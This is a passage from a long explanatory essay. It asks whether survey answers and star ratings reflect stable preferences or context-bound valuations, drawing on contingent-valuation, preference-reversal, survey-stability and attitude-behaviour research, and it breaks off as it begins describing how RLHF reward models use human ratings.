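| Importance, museum visitors | 3.78 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 4.26 |
| Satisfaction from contributing, Texans | 3.47 | 2.98 | 3.05 | 3.76 |
| Willingness to pay, Texans | $45 | $69 | $59 | $109 |

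All three ratings were higher for the reefs when people judged each problem alone, and higher for myeloma when they had seen both. People probably compared the reefs with other environmental problems at first, and myeloma with other diseases. They considered that human health might matter more only when they saw the two together.

Defenders of the preference reading can say that only the meaning of the words changed. "Important" may mean "important for an environmental problem" until a different kind of problem comes up. Kahneman and colleagues answer that a dollar means the same thing in any context, so a change in dollar answers must reflect a change in the valuation itself. In this experiment, context did affect willingness to pay, but it didn't reverse the order. People offered more for myeloma from the start, and the gap grew from $24 to $50.

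Two other comparisons do show reversals involving dollars. Seven pairs of problems each included one about the environment and one about public health. Some people said separately what they would pay for each remedy, and others chose which remedy to keep if they had to give one up. Among those who offered different amounts, 41% offered more for health, but 66% of choices favoured it. For pairs from the same category, payments and choices agreed.

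In the other reversal, 114 adults eligible for jury service set punitive damages for a business fraud, for a child's injury from a flawed safety cap, or for both. People who saw only one case gave a median of $5 million for the fraud or $2 million for the injury. Those who saw both gave medians of $0.5 million for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury.

Hanemann defended contingent valuation in 1994 by arguing that asking people how they would vote gives them a realistic task, and that their answers often predict real votes well. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the answers predict only a referendum with the same wording and context. People who vote on reefs alone might vote differently if the ballot also mentioned cancer.

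They also argue that people's answers shift towards the sum named in the question, an effect called *anchoring*. In one experiment, people first said whether they would pay a given sum to save 50,000 seabirds a year, and then stated the most they would pay. Their average offer was $20.30 after a question about $5, and $143.12 after a question about $400.

Carson argues that different question formats give people different incentives, so they should produce different answers. But the same researchers found a similar pattern when they asked about facts such as the height of California's tallest redwood, which nobody has an incentive to exaggerate. For both payments and facts, the average they inferred from yes-or-no answers was several times the average when people gave a number.

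### Are the answers invented?

The economist Jerry Hausman (not the philosopher Daniel Hausman) goes further than Kahneman and colleagues. His article *Contingent Valuation* (2012), which appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* as an opposing article by Carson, names three lasting problems. People overstate what they would really pay, they demand far more to give up a good than they would pay to get it, and their answers change too little with the quantity of the good. He believes that many respondents are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly", so he would give their answers no weight in public decisions.

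Carson answers that the overstatement comes mainly from experiments in which researchers tell people that their answers will have no effect. He thinks people have good reason to answer honestly if they believe the government may act on the survey and make everyone pay. He also cites 616 comparisons between survey estimates and estimates based on behaviour, such as what people spend on travel to a fishing site. The survey estimates averaged 0.89 times the behaviour-based estimates, and the correlation between them was 0.78. These comparisons are good evidence that survey answers can track preferences. But they cover goods that people use, so they don't directly test what someone would pay to protect a lake she will never visit. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (Haab, Interis and colleagues, 2013) also offers counterarguments to Hausman, without claiming to settle the debate.

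The museum study makes it hard to believe that people invent their answers entirely. If they had picked amounts at random, their average offers would not have ranked the 37 problems so reliably, or in nearly the same order as other people's ratings did. But each average came from at least 50 people, and differences between the problems explained only 4% of the variation in individual offers. A typical person may have had a real attitude to the falcon but largely made up the dollar amount.

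Kahneman and colleagues therefore suggest using people's attitudes but having someone else set the dollar amounts. Jurors could say how severe a punishment should be, and a judge could convert that into a sum. For environmental damage, experts and politicians could agree on prices for a few standard cases, and members of the public could say where a new case falls among them.

### Answers given as a citizen

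The philosopher Mark Sagoff proposes a third reading, in which people answer such questions as citizens. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he distinguishes what a person wants as a consumer from what she judges to be right for the community. He asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have enjoyed visiting the resort, but nearly all thought the government should not allow it. Sagoff considers it a mistake to put a dollar value on such a judgement. He thinks other people should assess the students' reasons, whose strength doesn't depend on how much the students would pay.

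On this reading, it may be reasonable to give the same answer about 2,000 birds and 200,000. A person may think that oil companies should cover their ponds, whatever the number of birds, and offer a sum to signal her support. Survey researchers often treat people who reason like this as a nuisance. Lopes and Kipperberg excluded about a quarter of their respondents for giving only reasons the researchers considered invalid, such as that shipping companies should pay, or "I feel it is not right to value the environment in money". Including these respondents weakened the evidence that people responded to the size of the spill.

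Sagoff's reading fits the anchoring results badly, since a citizen with a principle about oil ponds has no reason to offer seven times as much because someone mentioned $400. The preference reading can also explain his students' answers. They preferred an undeveloped valley to a resort, and if the resort existed, they would have preferred skiing there to staying at home. A person can consistently have both preferences because they compare different pairs of options.

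A contingent valuation survey framed as a referendum already asks for something close to a citizen's judgement. Carson and Sagoff can agree that a person who votes yes wants the government to act, and still disagree about whether economists should add up what everyone would pay and compare the total with the cost. Sagoff's account applies less easily to the documentary viewer's five stars, because he thinks citizens should be ready to defend their judgements to one another, and she could not say what was good about the film.

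## How does the way of asking change the valuation?

Netflix asked the documentary viewer to rate the film in stars. It could instead have asked which of two films was better, how much she would pay to see this one again, which film she wanted to watch next, or just what she thought of it. If she had one ranking of films to report, her answers should all agree, but she has to do something different to answer each question.

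| The question | What she must do | What the task makes prominent |
|---|---|---|
| Score one film | Turn an impression into a point on an arbitrary scale | Features she can judge without a comparison, and how the film ranks among others of its kind |
| Compare two films | Say which is better, feature by feature if she likes | Differences between the two, including ones that would mean little to her in isolation |
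| Name a price | Turn an impression into money | Anything already in money, and whether she is buying or selling |
| Choose one | Take one film and give up the other | The feature she considers most important |
| Describe it freely | Decide what to mention and find words for it | What she already cares about, and what is easy to put into words |

Scoring and choosing can give different results even when people see the same options at the same time. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment by Stephen Nowlis and Itamar Simonson in which people saw several products that differed in price and brand. Those who chose one product favoured cheap ones, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each product favoured expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic.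 Prices are easy to compare with each other, whereas a trusted brand is meaningful even without a comparison.

Amos Tversky and colleagues found that people also give extra weight to the most important feature when they choose. They described two candidates for an engineering job. One scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, and the other scored 78 and 91. Most people who chose between them took the candidate with more technical skill. Other people saw the candidates with one score missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Going by these numbers, most would have preferred the candidate who was better with people.

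### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A *preference reversal* occurs when two ways of asking put the same two objects in opposite orders. The best-known example comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. In earlier work, they had noticed that the odds mattered most when people chose between bets or rated their attractiveness, while the amounts of money mattered most when people named a price. They therefore designed pairs of bets like this one:

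- *Safe bet:* a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- *Long shot:* a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw each bet alone, imagined owning a ticket to play it, and named the lowest price at which they would sell. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The answers to six of the pairs divide up like this:

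| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out whether carelessness alone could produce this pattern. Suppose that people truly prefer the safe bet with probability p, and that they sometimes make mistakes in choosing and sometimes in pricing. If a and b are the shares in the top row of the table, and c and d those in the bottom row, then

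p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The right-hand side is about 0.29, but p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. If we set p to one half anyway, the two kinds of reversal, b and c, should be equally common, but b was about fourteen times as common as c. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they said they preferred the safe bet just as strongly when they later priced the long shot higher as when they didn't.

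Reversals were less common in a second experiment, in which people named the most they would pay to play each bet. Standard utility theory allows these buying prices to disagree with choices, because someone who pays for a bet has less money whatever happens. It allows no such disagreement for selling prices, which produced the most reversals, so a defender of the preference reading could not explain those reversals this way.

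In a third experiment, 14 men played the bets for real money after the experimenter had reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Six of them reversed at every opportunity and five sometimes did. The experimenter then tried to talk 11 of the men out of their inconsistencies. Six changed some answers after a little persuasion. Three gave in only after he explained how he could use their answers as a money pump, selling them the long shot, swapping it for the safe bet and buying that back for less. Two refused to change anything. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among customers at a Las Vegas casino.

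Lichtenstein and Slovic think that a person pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win, which is already in dollars, and lowers it to allow for the odds and the possible loss. The $4 prize hardly needs to be lowered, but the $16 prize needs to be lowered a lot, and people don't lower it enough. In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 more than the bets were worth, while those for safe bets averaged 7 cents less. One man, forgetting that his chance of winning a long shot was only 7 in 36, defended his price for it by saying that it was under half the prize.

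Slovic and two other colleagues later generalised this explanation into the *compatibility principle*, which holds that a feature counts for more when it is on the same scale as the answer. If the principle applies to stars, a critic's star rating of a film should influence a viewer's own star rating more than it influences her choice of what to watch.

### Two dictionaries

The compatibility principle can't explain every reversal. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and to say what they would pay. Everyone answered in dollars, but some saw one dictionary and others saw two. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on rationality, gives the average offers:

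| Dictionary | Seen alone | Seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

The $4 gap in valuations among people who saw only one dictionary was not statistically significant, though the reversal as a whole was. Hsee found a clearer case when students set salaries for two computer programmers. They offered more to the one with better grades when the programmers were judged separately, but more to the one with more experience when the two were judged side by side.

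According to Hsee, reversals between separate and joint evaluation occur when one feature is hard to judge in isolation. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Someone who sees only one dictionary therefore relies on the cover, while someone who sees both can tell that one has twice as many entries. Something similar may have happened when coral reefs lost their lead to a blood cancer once people saw both problems.

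To test the explanation, Hsee made the difficult feature easier to judge. He asked 202 students what they would pay for one or both of two CD players. One had less distortion and held 5 discs, while the other had more distortion and held 20. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound, but only some knew the usual range of distortion.

| Did they know the usual range of distortion? | How they saw the players | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
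|---|---|---|---|
| No | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| No | Side by side | $228 | $204 |
| Yes | Alone | $222 | $177 |
| Yes | Side by side | $222 | $186 |

The reversal disappeared when students knew the range. This is good evidence for Hsee's explanation, because the players and the way of answering stayed the same.

Hsee and colleagues found that ratings also depend on whether people know the range of possible values. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given her result on an unfamiliar exam. When students knew nothing else about the exam, the average rating was 5.13 for a result of 1,100 and 5.84 for a result of 1,400. When they knew that 1,100 was the worst possible result and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.04 and 8.30. Two films with almost the same star rating may therefore differ in a way that viewers would care about if they knew how to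 judge it.

Side-by-side answers may not always show people's real preferences. They seem to in another of Hsee's examples. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The answer is less clear in an experiment by Max Bazerman and colleagues, where people considered two ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour: $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour, or $500 each. Side by side, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable, but when they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal one the higher rating. Perhaps comparing the settlements corrected an overreaction to unequal treatment, or perhaps it made an extra $100 seem more important than it would feel afterwards. The same doubt arises when researchers choose between ratings and pairwise comparisons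 of chatbot answers.

### Answers that change between interviews

The people who priced bets and dictionaries seem to have constructed their preferences when asked, but their answers still followed a predictable pattern. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that many survey answers are non-attitudes, given by people who have no view on the question.

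Converse used a survey that asked the same Americans the same political questions several times, about two years apart. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private businessmen. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Gradual changes of mind didn't explain this, because people's third answers could be predicted as well from their first answers as from their second.

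Converse concluded that, on the question about power and housing, a small group had fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. If so, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must have been answering at random, and the correlation between their second and third answers should be zero. Converse found a correlation of 0.004. Those who hadn't switched would be a mixture of both groups, and for them Converse predicted a correlation of 0.47 and found 0.49.

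This fit doesn't rule out people with moderate leanings, though Converse thought they were unnecessary to explain the data. Suppose that some people agree with the statement three times in four and everyone else agrees one time in four. Both kinds of person are as likely to agree and then disagree as to disagree and then agree, since the probability is 3/4 × 1/4 either way. Among people who switched, the correlation between the second and third answers is therefore again zero. If equal numbers lean each way, the prediction for people who didn't switch also matches Converse's.

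One way to reduce non-attitudes is to let people say they have no opinion. In experiments in the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that mentioning this option typically led about a fifth more people to take it. They also asked about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, which hardly anyone had heard of. About 30% of people gave an opinion when the question didn't mention the option and about 10% when it did, so some answers to the ordinary question were evidently non-attitudes.

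But the answers that remain when people can say "don't know" don't seem to be more reliable. In *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, Alwin and Krosnick studied 96 survey questions and found that those with a "don't know" option were no more reliable than the rest. Krosnick has since argued that the option also attracts people who have a view but don't want to make the effort to work it out.

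Other political scientists blame the questions. A person with a steady opinion might wonder what "things like electric power and housing" covers, and interpret it differently each time. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen estimated the effect of such vagueness and concluded that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency Converse had found. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, so that chance errors would cancel out. The averages were much more stable than answers to single questions.

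Converse had anticipated the objection. Some people answered the same question steadily and others apparently at random, so he thought the question alone couldn't be at fault. He also found that when people had brought up a subject themselves while talking freely to the interviewer, their answers to the fixed questions on it were nearly as steady as people's party loyalties. This suggests that a free description can help to show who has a view, even if it is harder to turn into a number. *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (2018), by Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, is consistent with this. It found that when Americans answered the same 13 policy questions about seven weeks apart, instability explained 38% of the variation in answers among the politically well informed and 51% among the rest.

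Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, conclude that human responses are partly random by nature. They doubt that answers change mainly because people lack real opinions or because the questions are bad. In 53 surveys, they asked people the same two-option question twice within a few minutes, with other questions in between, and on average 23% changed their answer. They also rewrote four questions from a national election survey to remove known faults, but people changed their answers about as often as before.

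The figure of 23% would arise if 46% of people answered at random and the rest always gave the same answer. It would also arise if everyone gave their usual answer 87% of the time, in which case a single answer would usually, but not always, reflect a real leaning. In most of the questions, people chose between two imaginary options with several features each, so answers to an easy question about a film may be more consistent.

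### Questions that create what they measure

Feldman and Lynch (1988), in *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement*, argued that a question can create the attitude or intention a researcher wants to measure. Someone with no opinion has to form one to answer. If she later makes a related decision, she may rely on that answer because it comes to mind more easily than other relevant information. Her behaviour then matches her answer, and the researcher concludes that the survey measured something she had all along. Feldman and Lynch call this *self-generated validity*.

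In 1993 Vicki Morwitz and colleagues reported, from a sample of more than 40,000 people, that asking people whether they intended to buy a car raised their rate of car buying over the next six months by more than 35%. Few people buy a car in any six months, so the question probably changed the behaviour of only a small share of them. Later meta-analyses of similar experiments, on behaviour such as voting and giving blood, have found small effects on average.

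Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005), in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*, estimated how much surveys strengthen the link between intentions and purchases. They used data from surveyed consumers to estimate the pre-survey intentions of both this group and similar consumers who weren't surveyed, and compared these estimates with what each group bought. The correlation was on average 58% higher among the surveyed consumers. MarketingProfs, a website for marketers, explains that this is a problem for companies that forecast sales by following up survey respondents, because the rest of the public is less likely to act on its intentions.

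These studies concerned what people intended to buy, but something similar could happen with star ratings. Suppose the viewer's five stars were a spontaneous valuation. A year later, she sees them beside the film's title, assumes that she must have loved it, and picks it over a comedy. Her passing valuation now guides her choice because the service recorded it. The preference reading may then be true of her, even though it was false when she gave the rating.

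### Measurement error or sensitivity to context

Many psychologists believe people have lasting attitudes, which their shifting answers express imperfectly. Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, for example, accept that a person's judgements vary with the setting, but say they vary around an average determined by her attitude. Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, argues that we don't need to assume any lasting attitude. In his view, people form evaluations when they need them, from whatever comes to mind, and benefit from doing so. A hungry person has good reason to evaluate food differently from someone who has just eaten. Schwarz calls enduring attitudes "an observer's dream, but an actor's nightmare", because they would make people easier to predict but worse at responding to their situation.

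Schwarz can also explain why some answers stay the same. People who draw on similar information each time will reach similar verdicts, and frequently used information comes to mind more easily. He adds that strong attitudes seem no less vulnerable to the wording and order of questions than weak ones, which counts against the view that only non-attitudes shift. Even quick, automatic evaluations depend on context. In one priming experiment, the same photographs of Black faces produced more negative responses against a background of a city street than against a church.

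Schwarz believes that no experiment can settle whether people have attitudes or construct judgements, because any result is compatible with both views. But some results count against simple versions of each. Random error would raise the price of a torn dictionary about as often as it lowered it, so it can't explain why side-by-side comparison raises the average. Sensitivity to context doesn't easily explain why 23% of people change their answers within minutes, when little has happened except a few more survey questions. Some effects of context also aren't useful adaptations, such as offering more for 24 pieces of dinnerware than for 31.

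The two views imply different ways to use several ratings of one film by the same viewer. If the differences between the ratings are error, their average is the best estimate of her opinion. If Schwarz is right, a rating from a tired Friday and one from a free Sunday are separate judgements, and the average may not match her opinion on either evening. The Friday rating alone would then be a better guide to what she would think of the film on another Friday.

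## When do ratings predict choices?

Anyone who uses star ratings to predict what people will watch needs to know how often people choose what they rate highly. Psychologists have spent about a century studying a similar question, whether people who view something favourably go on to act favourably towards it. On average they do, and this is the best evidence for the preference reading.

Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's attitudes and their later behaviour. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, pooled six meta-analyses covering 426 studies and found a correlation of 0.30. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) reported an average of 0.36 for openly stated attitudes. If attitudes and behaviour both follow a bell curve, a correlation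 of 0.30 means that someone with a more favourable attitude than average has about a 60% chance of acting more favourably than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

Some of this link may come from habit. A person who has jogged for years probably likes jogging and will probably jog next week, whether or not she does it because she likes it. When researchers took past behaviour into account, the correlation fell to 0.14. Conner and Norman think this may be too low, because researchers usually measure past and future behaviour in the same way, which makes the two look more alike. They also report that when experimenters change people's attitudes by a medium amount, behaviour changes by a small amount. Attitudes seem to have some effect of their own.

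Conner and Norman focused mainly on attitudes towards acts, such as exercising regularly, whereas a star rating concerns an object. The results for objects are less consistent. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) cites one meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.14 and another that found 0.39. In a review from the late 1970s, 25 of 54 studies found no significant link.

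### Conditions that raise the correlation

*Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) reviews what makes an attitude a good predictor of behaviour. It covers only experiments in which people formed an attitude towards something new to them, such as a set of puzzles or a proposed university exam, so old habits could not explain the results. Across 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants, the average correlation between attitude and behaviour was 0.52. This is higher than in the other reviews, perhaps because nearly all the experiments took place in laboratories and the researchers often measured behaviour within minutes.

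| What differed | Correlation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| What the attitude was about | The object: 0.44 | The act itself: 0.58 |
| How often people stated it before acting | Once: 0.48 | Repeatedly: 0.59 |
| Whether they answered and acted in similar privacy | No: 0.37 | Yes: 0.54 |
| Whether their focus when forming the attitude suited the later act | No: 0.23 | Yes: 0.56 |
| What they learned about the object | Good and bad points: 0.43 | Only good or only bad points: 0.55 |
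| Whether they had tried the object | No: 0.52 | Yes: 0.41 |

The row about focus has the largest gap, but only eight of its results came from mismatched cases. In some of these experiments, people thought about how a set of puzzles made them feel, then either played with the puzzles for fun or used them to practise for a test. Their feelings predicted their play better than their practice. Similarly, if a viewer rates a documentary by how much she learned, her rating may poorly predict what she will watch to relax.

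Glasman and Albarracín found that attitudes correlated more strongly with behavior when people had direct experience of the object, once they allowed for other differences between experiments. Without that adjustment, the correlation was weaker for people who had tried the object, but many of the experiments with direct experience used trivial puzzles and asked about the puzzles rather than about playing with them. In one of the experiments, liking some puzzles correlated with later playing with them at 0.54 for people who had already tried them and 0.20 for people who had not.

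Attitudes that changed little between two measurements also predicted behaviour better, as one would expect, since an attitude someone no longer holds can't affect what they do. Attitudes that came to mind quickly were better predictors too, although this was clear only when Glasman and Albarracín compared groups within the same research report. Stating an attitude several times makes it come to mind more quickly, so researchers who repeatedly ask for people's opinions may strengthen the link they are trying to measure, as Feldman and Lynch warned.

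People's attitudes to an object and to an act involving it can differ because the act may have drawbacks of its own. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, point out that someone can love Yosemite National Park but not want to visit it because of the drive and the crowds. A general attitude predicts many acts combined better than it predicts a single act. Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen (1974) asked people how they felt about being religious and which of 100 religious behaviours, such as praying before meals, they had performed. The attitude predicted single behaviours poorly but strongly predicted the total. By analogy, the viewer's five stars might be a poor predictor of what she chooses on Friday night, but a better predictor of a combined score for whether she recommends the film, reads about its subject and defends it in an argument.

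Tormala and Rucker also note that what people do depends on their attitudes to the alternatives. This matters for the preference reading, which concerns one person's ranking of several things, whereas attitude researchers have often compared different people's attitudes to one thing. Suppose Ann gives a documentary four stars and a comedy five, while Ben gives the documentary three and the comedy two. Each watches the film they rated higher. A researcher who compared only their documentary ratings would find that Ann rated it higher but Ben chose it. The published correlations could therefore be modest even if most people usually choose what they rate highest.

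Ratings could also predict choices only modestly because the relationship isn't a straight line. In *The Attitude–Behavior Relationship Revisited* (2021), Bechler and colleagues studied 4,101 people and 321,876 online reviews, and found that behaviour changed most where attitudes crossed from negative to positive, and much less between moderately and extremely positive. In one study, people rated candidates for the US Congress from 1 to 9 and later reported whether they had voted for them. Reported voting for a candidate rose far more between ratings of 4 and 6 than between 6 and 9.

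If the same pattern holds for films, the difference between two stars and four should be a better predictor of what someone will do than the difference between four and five. The result fits the valuation reading, because a preference ranking has no point that separates good from bad. But a voter can also stay at home, and a viewer can turn off the television, so a rating just above the middle may express a preference for the option over doing nothing.

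### Choices predicted from brain activity

Brain scans can test whether people's reactions to goods predict their choices when nobody has asked for a rating. In *Choice from non-choice*, Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011) scanned people while they just looked at consumer goods one at a time. The same people later chose between pairs of those goods outside the scanner. Activity in the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex during viewing predicted these choices. Levy and colleagues concluded that these areas represent value in a similar way whether or not a choice is required.

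Alec Smith and three colleagues extended the idea in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2014). They built statistical models of the link between people's choices and their brain activity when they weren't choosing, then used the models to predict choices about new items and by new groups of people. They wanted to estimate what people would choose when economists have no choices to observe.

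Predictions of this kind can beat chance and still often be wrong. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) used brain activity to predict which of two food packages people would pick. The most successful brain areas gave 61.2% accuracy, against 50% for chance. The participants were choosing while their brain activity was measured, so the result doesn't show how accurate the predictions would have been if they had only viewed the packages.

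These experiments favour the preference reading over a version of the valuation reading on which evaluation and choice are unrelated. They don't rule out the more plausible version, on which a person may value a thing without facing a choice and draw on that valuation if a choice comes up. Hayden and Niv's point about attention applies here too, since people may look more closely at some goods and later choose them without having ranked them.

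### Films people mean to watch

In 1999 Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman asked people to pick three films from a list of 24 and watch them on different days. Some of the films were highbrow, such as *Schindler's List*, and others lowbrow, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. Most people picked a lowbrow film to watch the same day, but when they picked in advance, most chose highbrow films for the later dates, including about seven in ten for the last date. These are choices rather than ratings, but the choices for later dates look much more like the star ratings Netflix used to collect than the same-day choices do.

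In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman found a similar pattern among paying customers, using four months of records from an online DVD rental company. The same customer typically kept films that people feel they should watch, such as documentaries, for longer than films they simply want to watch, such as action films. When customers rented a "should" film before a "want" film, they were slightly more likely to return the two in the opposite order. The difference shrank as customers gained experience, which suggests that they learned not to order films they would put off watching. However, the company knew only when a disc came back, not why the customer had kept it. Someone may have saved a long documentary for a free evening and then enjoyed it as much as she had hoped.

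Netflix's complaint about five-star documentaries fits what Read and colleagues found, because customers who rent DVDs by post choose days ahead, while those who stream choose for the next two hours. Another reason Netflix dropped stars in 2017 was that members gave about three times as many ratings when it tested thumbs, according to Variety. If Bechler and colleagues are right, a thumbs up or down also keeps the distinction that matters most for behaviour, though it doesn't separate films people admired from films they found pleasant enough.

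Netflix's evidence is also biased, because people mostly rate films they have watched, and they chose those films because they expected to like them. We don't see ratings for the thousands of films they passed over. If we did, ratings and choices would probably agree much better, because most of us would give low ratings to many of the films we never consider watching.

### Posts people engage with but don't want

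Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter users' engagement to their stated wishes in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts largely by how likely a user was to engage with them, such as by clicking, replying or sharing. In early 2023, the researchers collected the posts the algorithm put at the top of several hundred users' feeds, along with the latest posts from accounts those users followed. They then asked the users about each post, including whether they wanted to be shown posts like it.

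The algorithm favoured angry political posts that attacked the other side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked to those in the chronological feed. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted, users saw less angry and hostile material but may have seen more posts they already agreed with.

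A user who says she doesn't want to be shown such posts has expressed a preference about her feed, so this isn't a clear case of valuation without preference. Her angry reply to one of them shows that it provoked her, but doesn't show that she would have chosen to see it. Her statement and her reply are conflicting evidence about what she prefers, and engagement seems to be the weaker kind. The viewer's five-star rating is different, because it isn't a statement about what she wants to see next.

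### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach distinguish "liking", the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", the motivation to get it. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished philosophy paper, describes some of their evidence. When researchers stimulate one part of a rat's ventral striatum, the rat shows more signs of enjoying its food but eats no more of it. When they stimulate another part, it eats more vigorously without seeming to enjoy the food more. Richard Holton and Berridge have used the distinction to explain addiction, in which a person may feel a powerful urge to take a drug she no longer enjoys.

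Milder cases are common. The philosopher who wrote the paper often plays one more game of solitaire after it stops being enjoyable. According to *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, people will also choose to look at pictures of death and violence when they could look at neutral ones. Presumably few of them would say they like the pictures.

*Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions* (Weber, Kahnt and colleagues, 2018) tested whether ordinary ratings of liking and wanting can differ. Twenty-eight people rated how much they liked and how much they wanted everyday items, such as a game of pick-up sticks. They then won half of the items in a computer game and rated all of them again.

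| | Rating of liking | Rating of wanting |
|---|---|---|
| Items they had won | No change | Fell |
| Items they had lost | Fell | No change |

People still liked a thing they had won but wanted it less, presumably because they already had it. Similarly, the documentary viewer may still like the film but not want to see it again because she has already seen it. This would explain why she doesn't replay it, but not why she avoids other documentaries.

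A defender of the preference reading can answer that a second set of pick-up sticks is worth less than a first, so the options had changed while the preference stayed the same. This is a good answer about wanting, but it doesn't explain why people's liking for the items they had lost decreased. Perhaps they were consoling themselves. Ratings of liking and wanting still mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.79 before the game and 0.78 after it, so how much people liked the items could have been used to predict fairly well how much they wanted them.

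Weber and colleagues used "liking" and "wanting" in their everyday sense and relied on what people told them. Berridge's terms refer to brain processes that people may be unable to report. The rat studies are therefore weak evidence about star ratings, and an addict's craving is a poor model for choosing a comedy after work.

### Three explanations of a mismatch

When a person rates one thing higher but chooses another, her rating may have expressed a valuation that did not affect her choices. Or she may have preferred the thing she rated higher but given in to temptation. Or her rating may have expressed a preference about different options, such as which film should win a prize. A single mismatch fits all three explanations, so we need to know what she would do in other situations to tell which is correct.

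| Situation | The valuation never bore on choice | Temptation won | The preference was about other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks today for next Friday | A comedy | A documentary | A comedy, if next Friday will be much like this one |
| She can block comedies for that evening | She declines | She may accept | She declines |
| She votes on which film gets a prize | No prediction | The documentary, if she admires it | The documentary |
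| A critic persuades her that the film is bad | No choice changes | Her plans change, and perhaps her choices | Her vote changes |

The offer to block comedies is the most useful test for temptation. A person with no inclination to watch documentaries has no reason to restrict herself, and neither does someone who really prefers comedies on Fridays. People who pay for website blockers or leave their phones in another room show that they expect to be tempted. Refusing the offer is weaker evidence, since a person who is tempted may still refuse because she is too confident of her willpower or wants to keep her options open.

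Picking in advance is easier to arrange but harder to interpret. Someone may choose *Schindler's List* for next week because she likes to think of herself as someone who watches such films, or because she has trouble imagining how tired she will be. In either case, her advance choice is no more authoritative than the one she makes on the night. It would help to ask her afterwards which film she is glad to have watched, though her answer would be another rating.

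By these tests, the DVD customers look more like people with preferences than the documentary viewer does. They ordered the documentaries, so their opinion of such films had already guided one choice. They may have watched something else first because they gave in to temptation, or because they sensibly wanted to save a demanding film for a suitable evening. When such an evening comes, a customer who was waiting for it should watch the film, whereas one who kept giving in to temptation should put it off again.

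The critic in the last row provides the best test for a valuation that never affects choice. If the viewer's opinion of the film changes but nothing she does changes with it, her opinion wasn't guiding her. Researchers would have to look at many kinds of choice, because she might stop recommending the film but watch the same comedies as before. Evidence from attempts to change people's behaviour suggests that the effect of opinions on choices would usually be a matter of degree. Albarracín and colleagues ranked eight targets for such attempts by how much targeting them changes behaviour. Attitudes towards the act itself ranked second, and attitudes towards an object ranked sixth.

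## What is lost when a rating becomes a training target?

If a film service misreads a viewer's five stars, it recommends the wrong film and she can watch something else, but a company that trains a chatbot on ratings uses them to decide how the chatbot will answer everyone. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

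### From the rater's screen to the trained model

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe how the chip company NVIDIA collected and used one set of judgements:

1. A rater reads a prompt and two answers. She scores each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.
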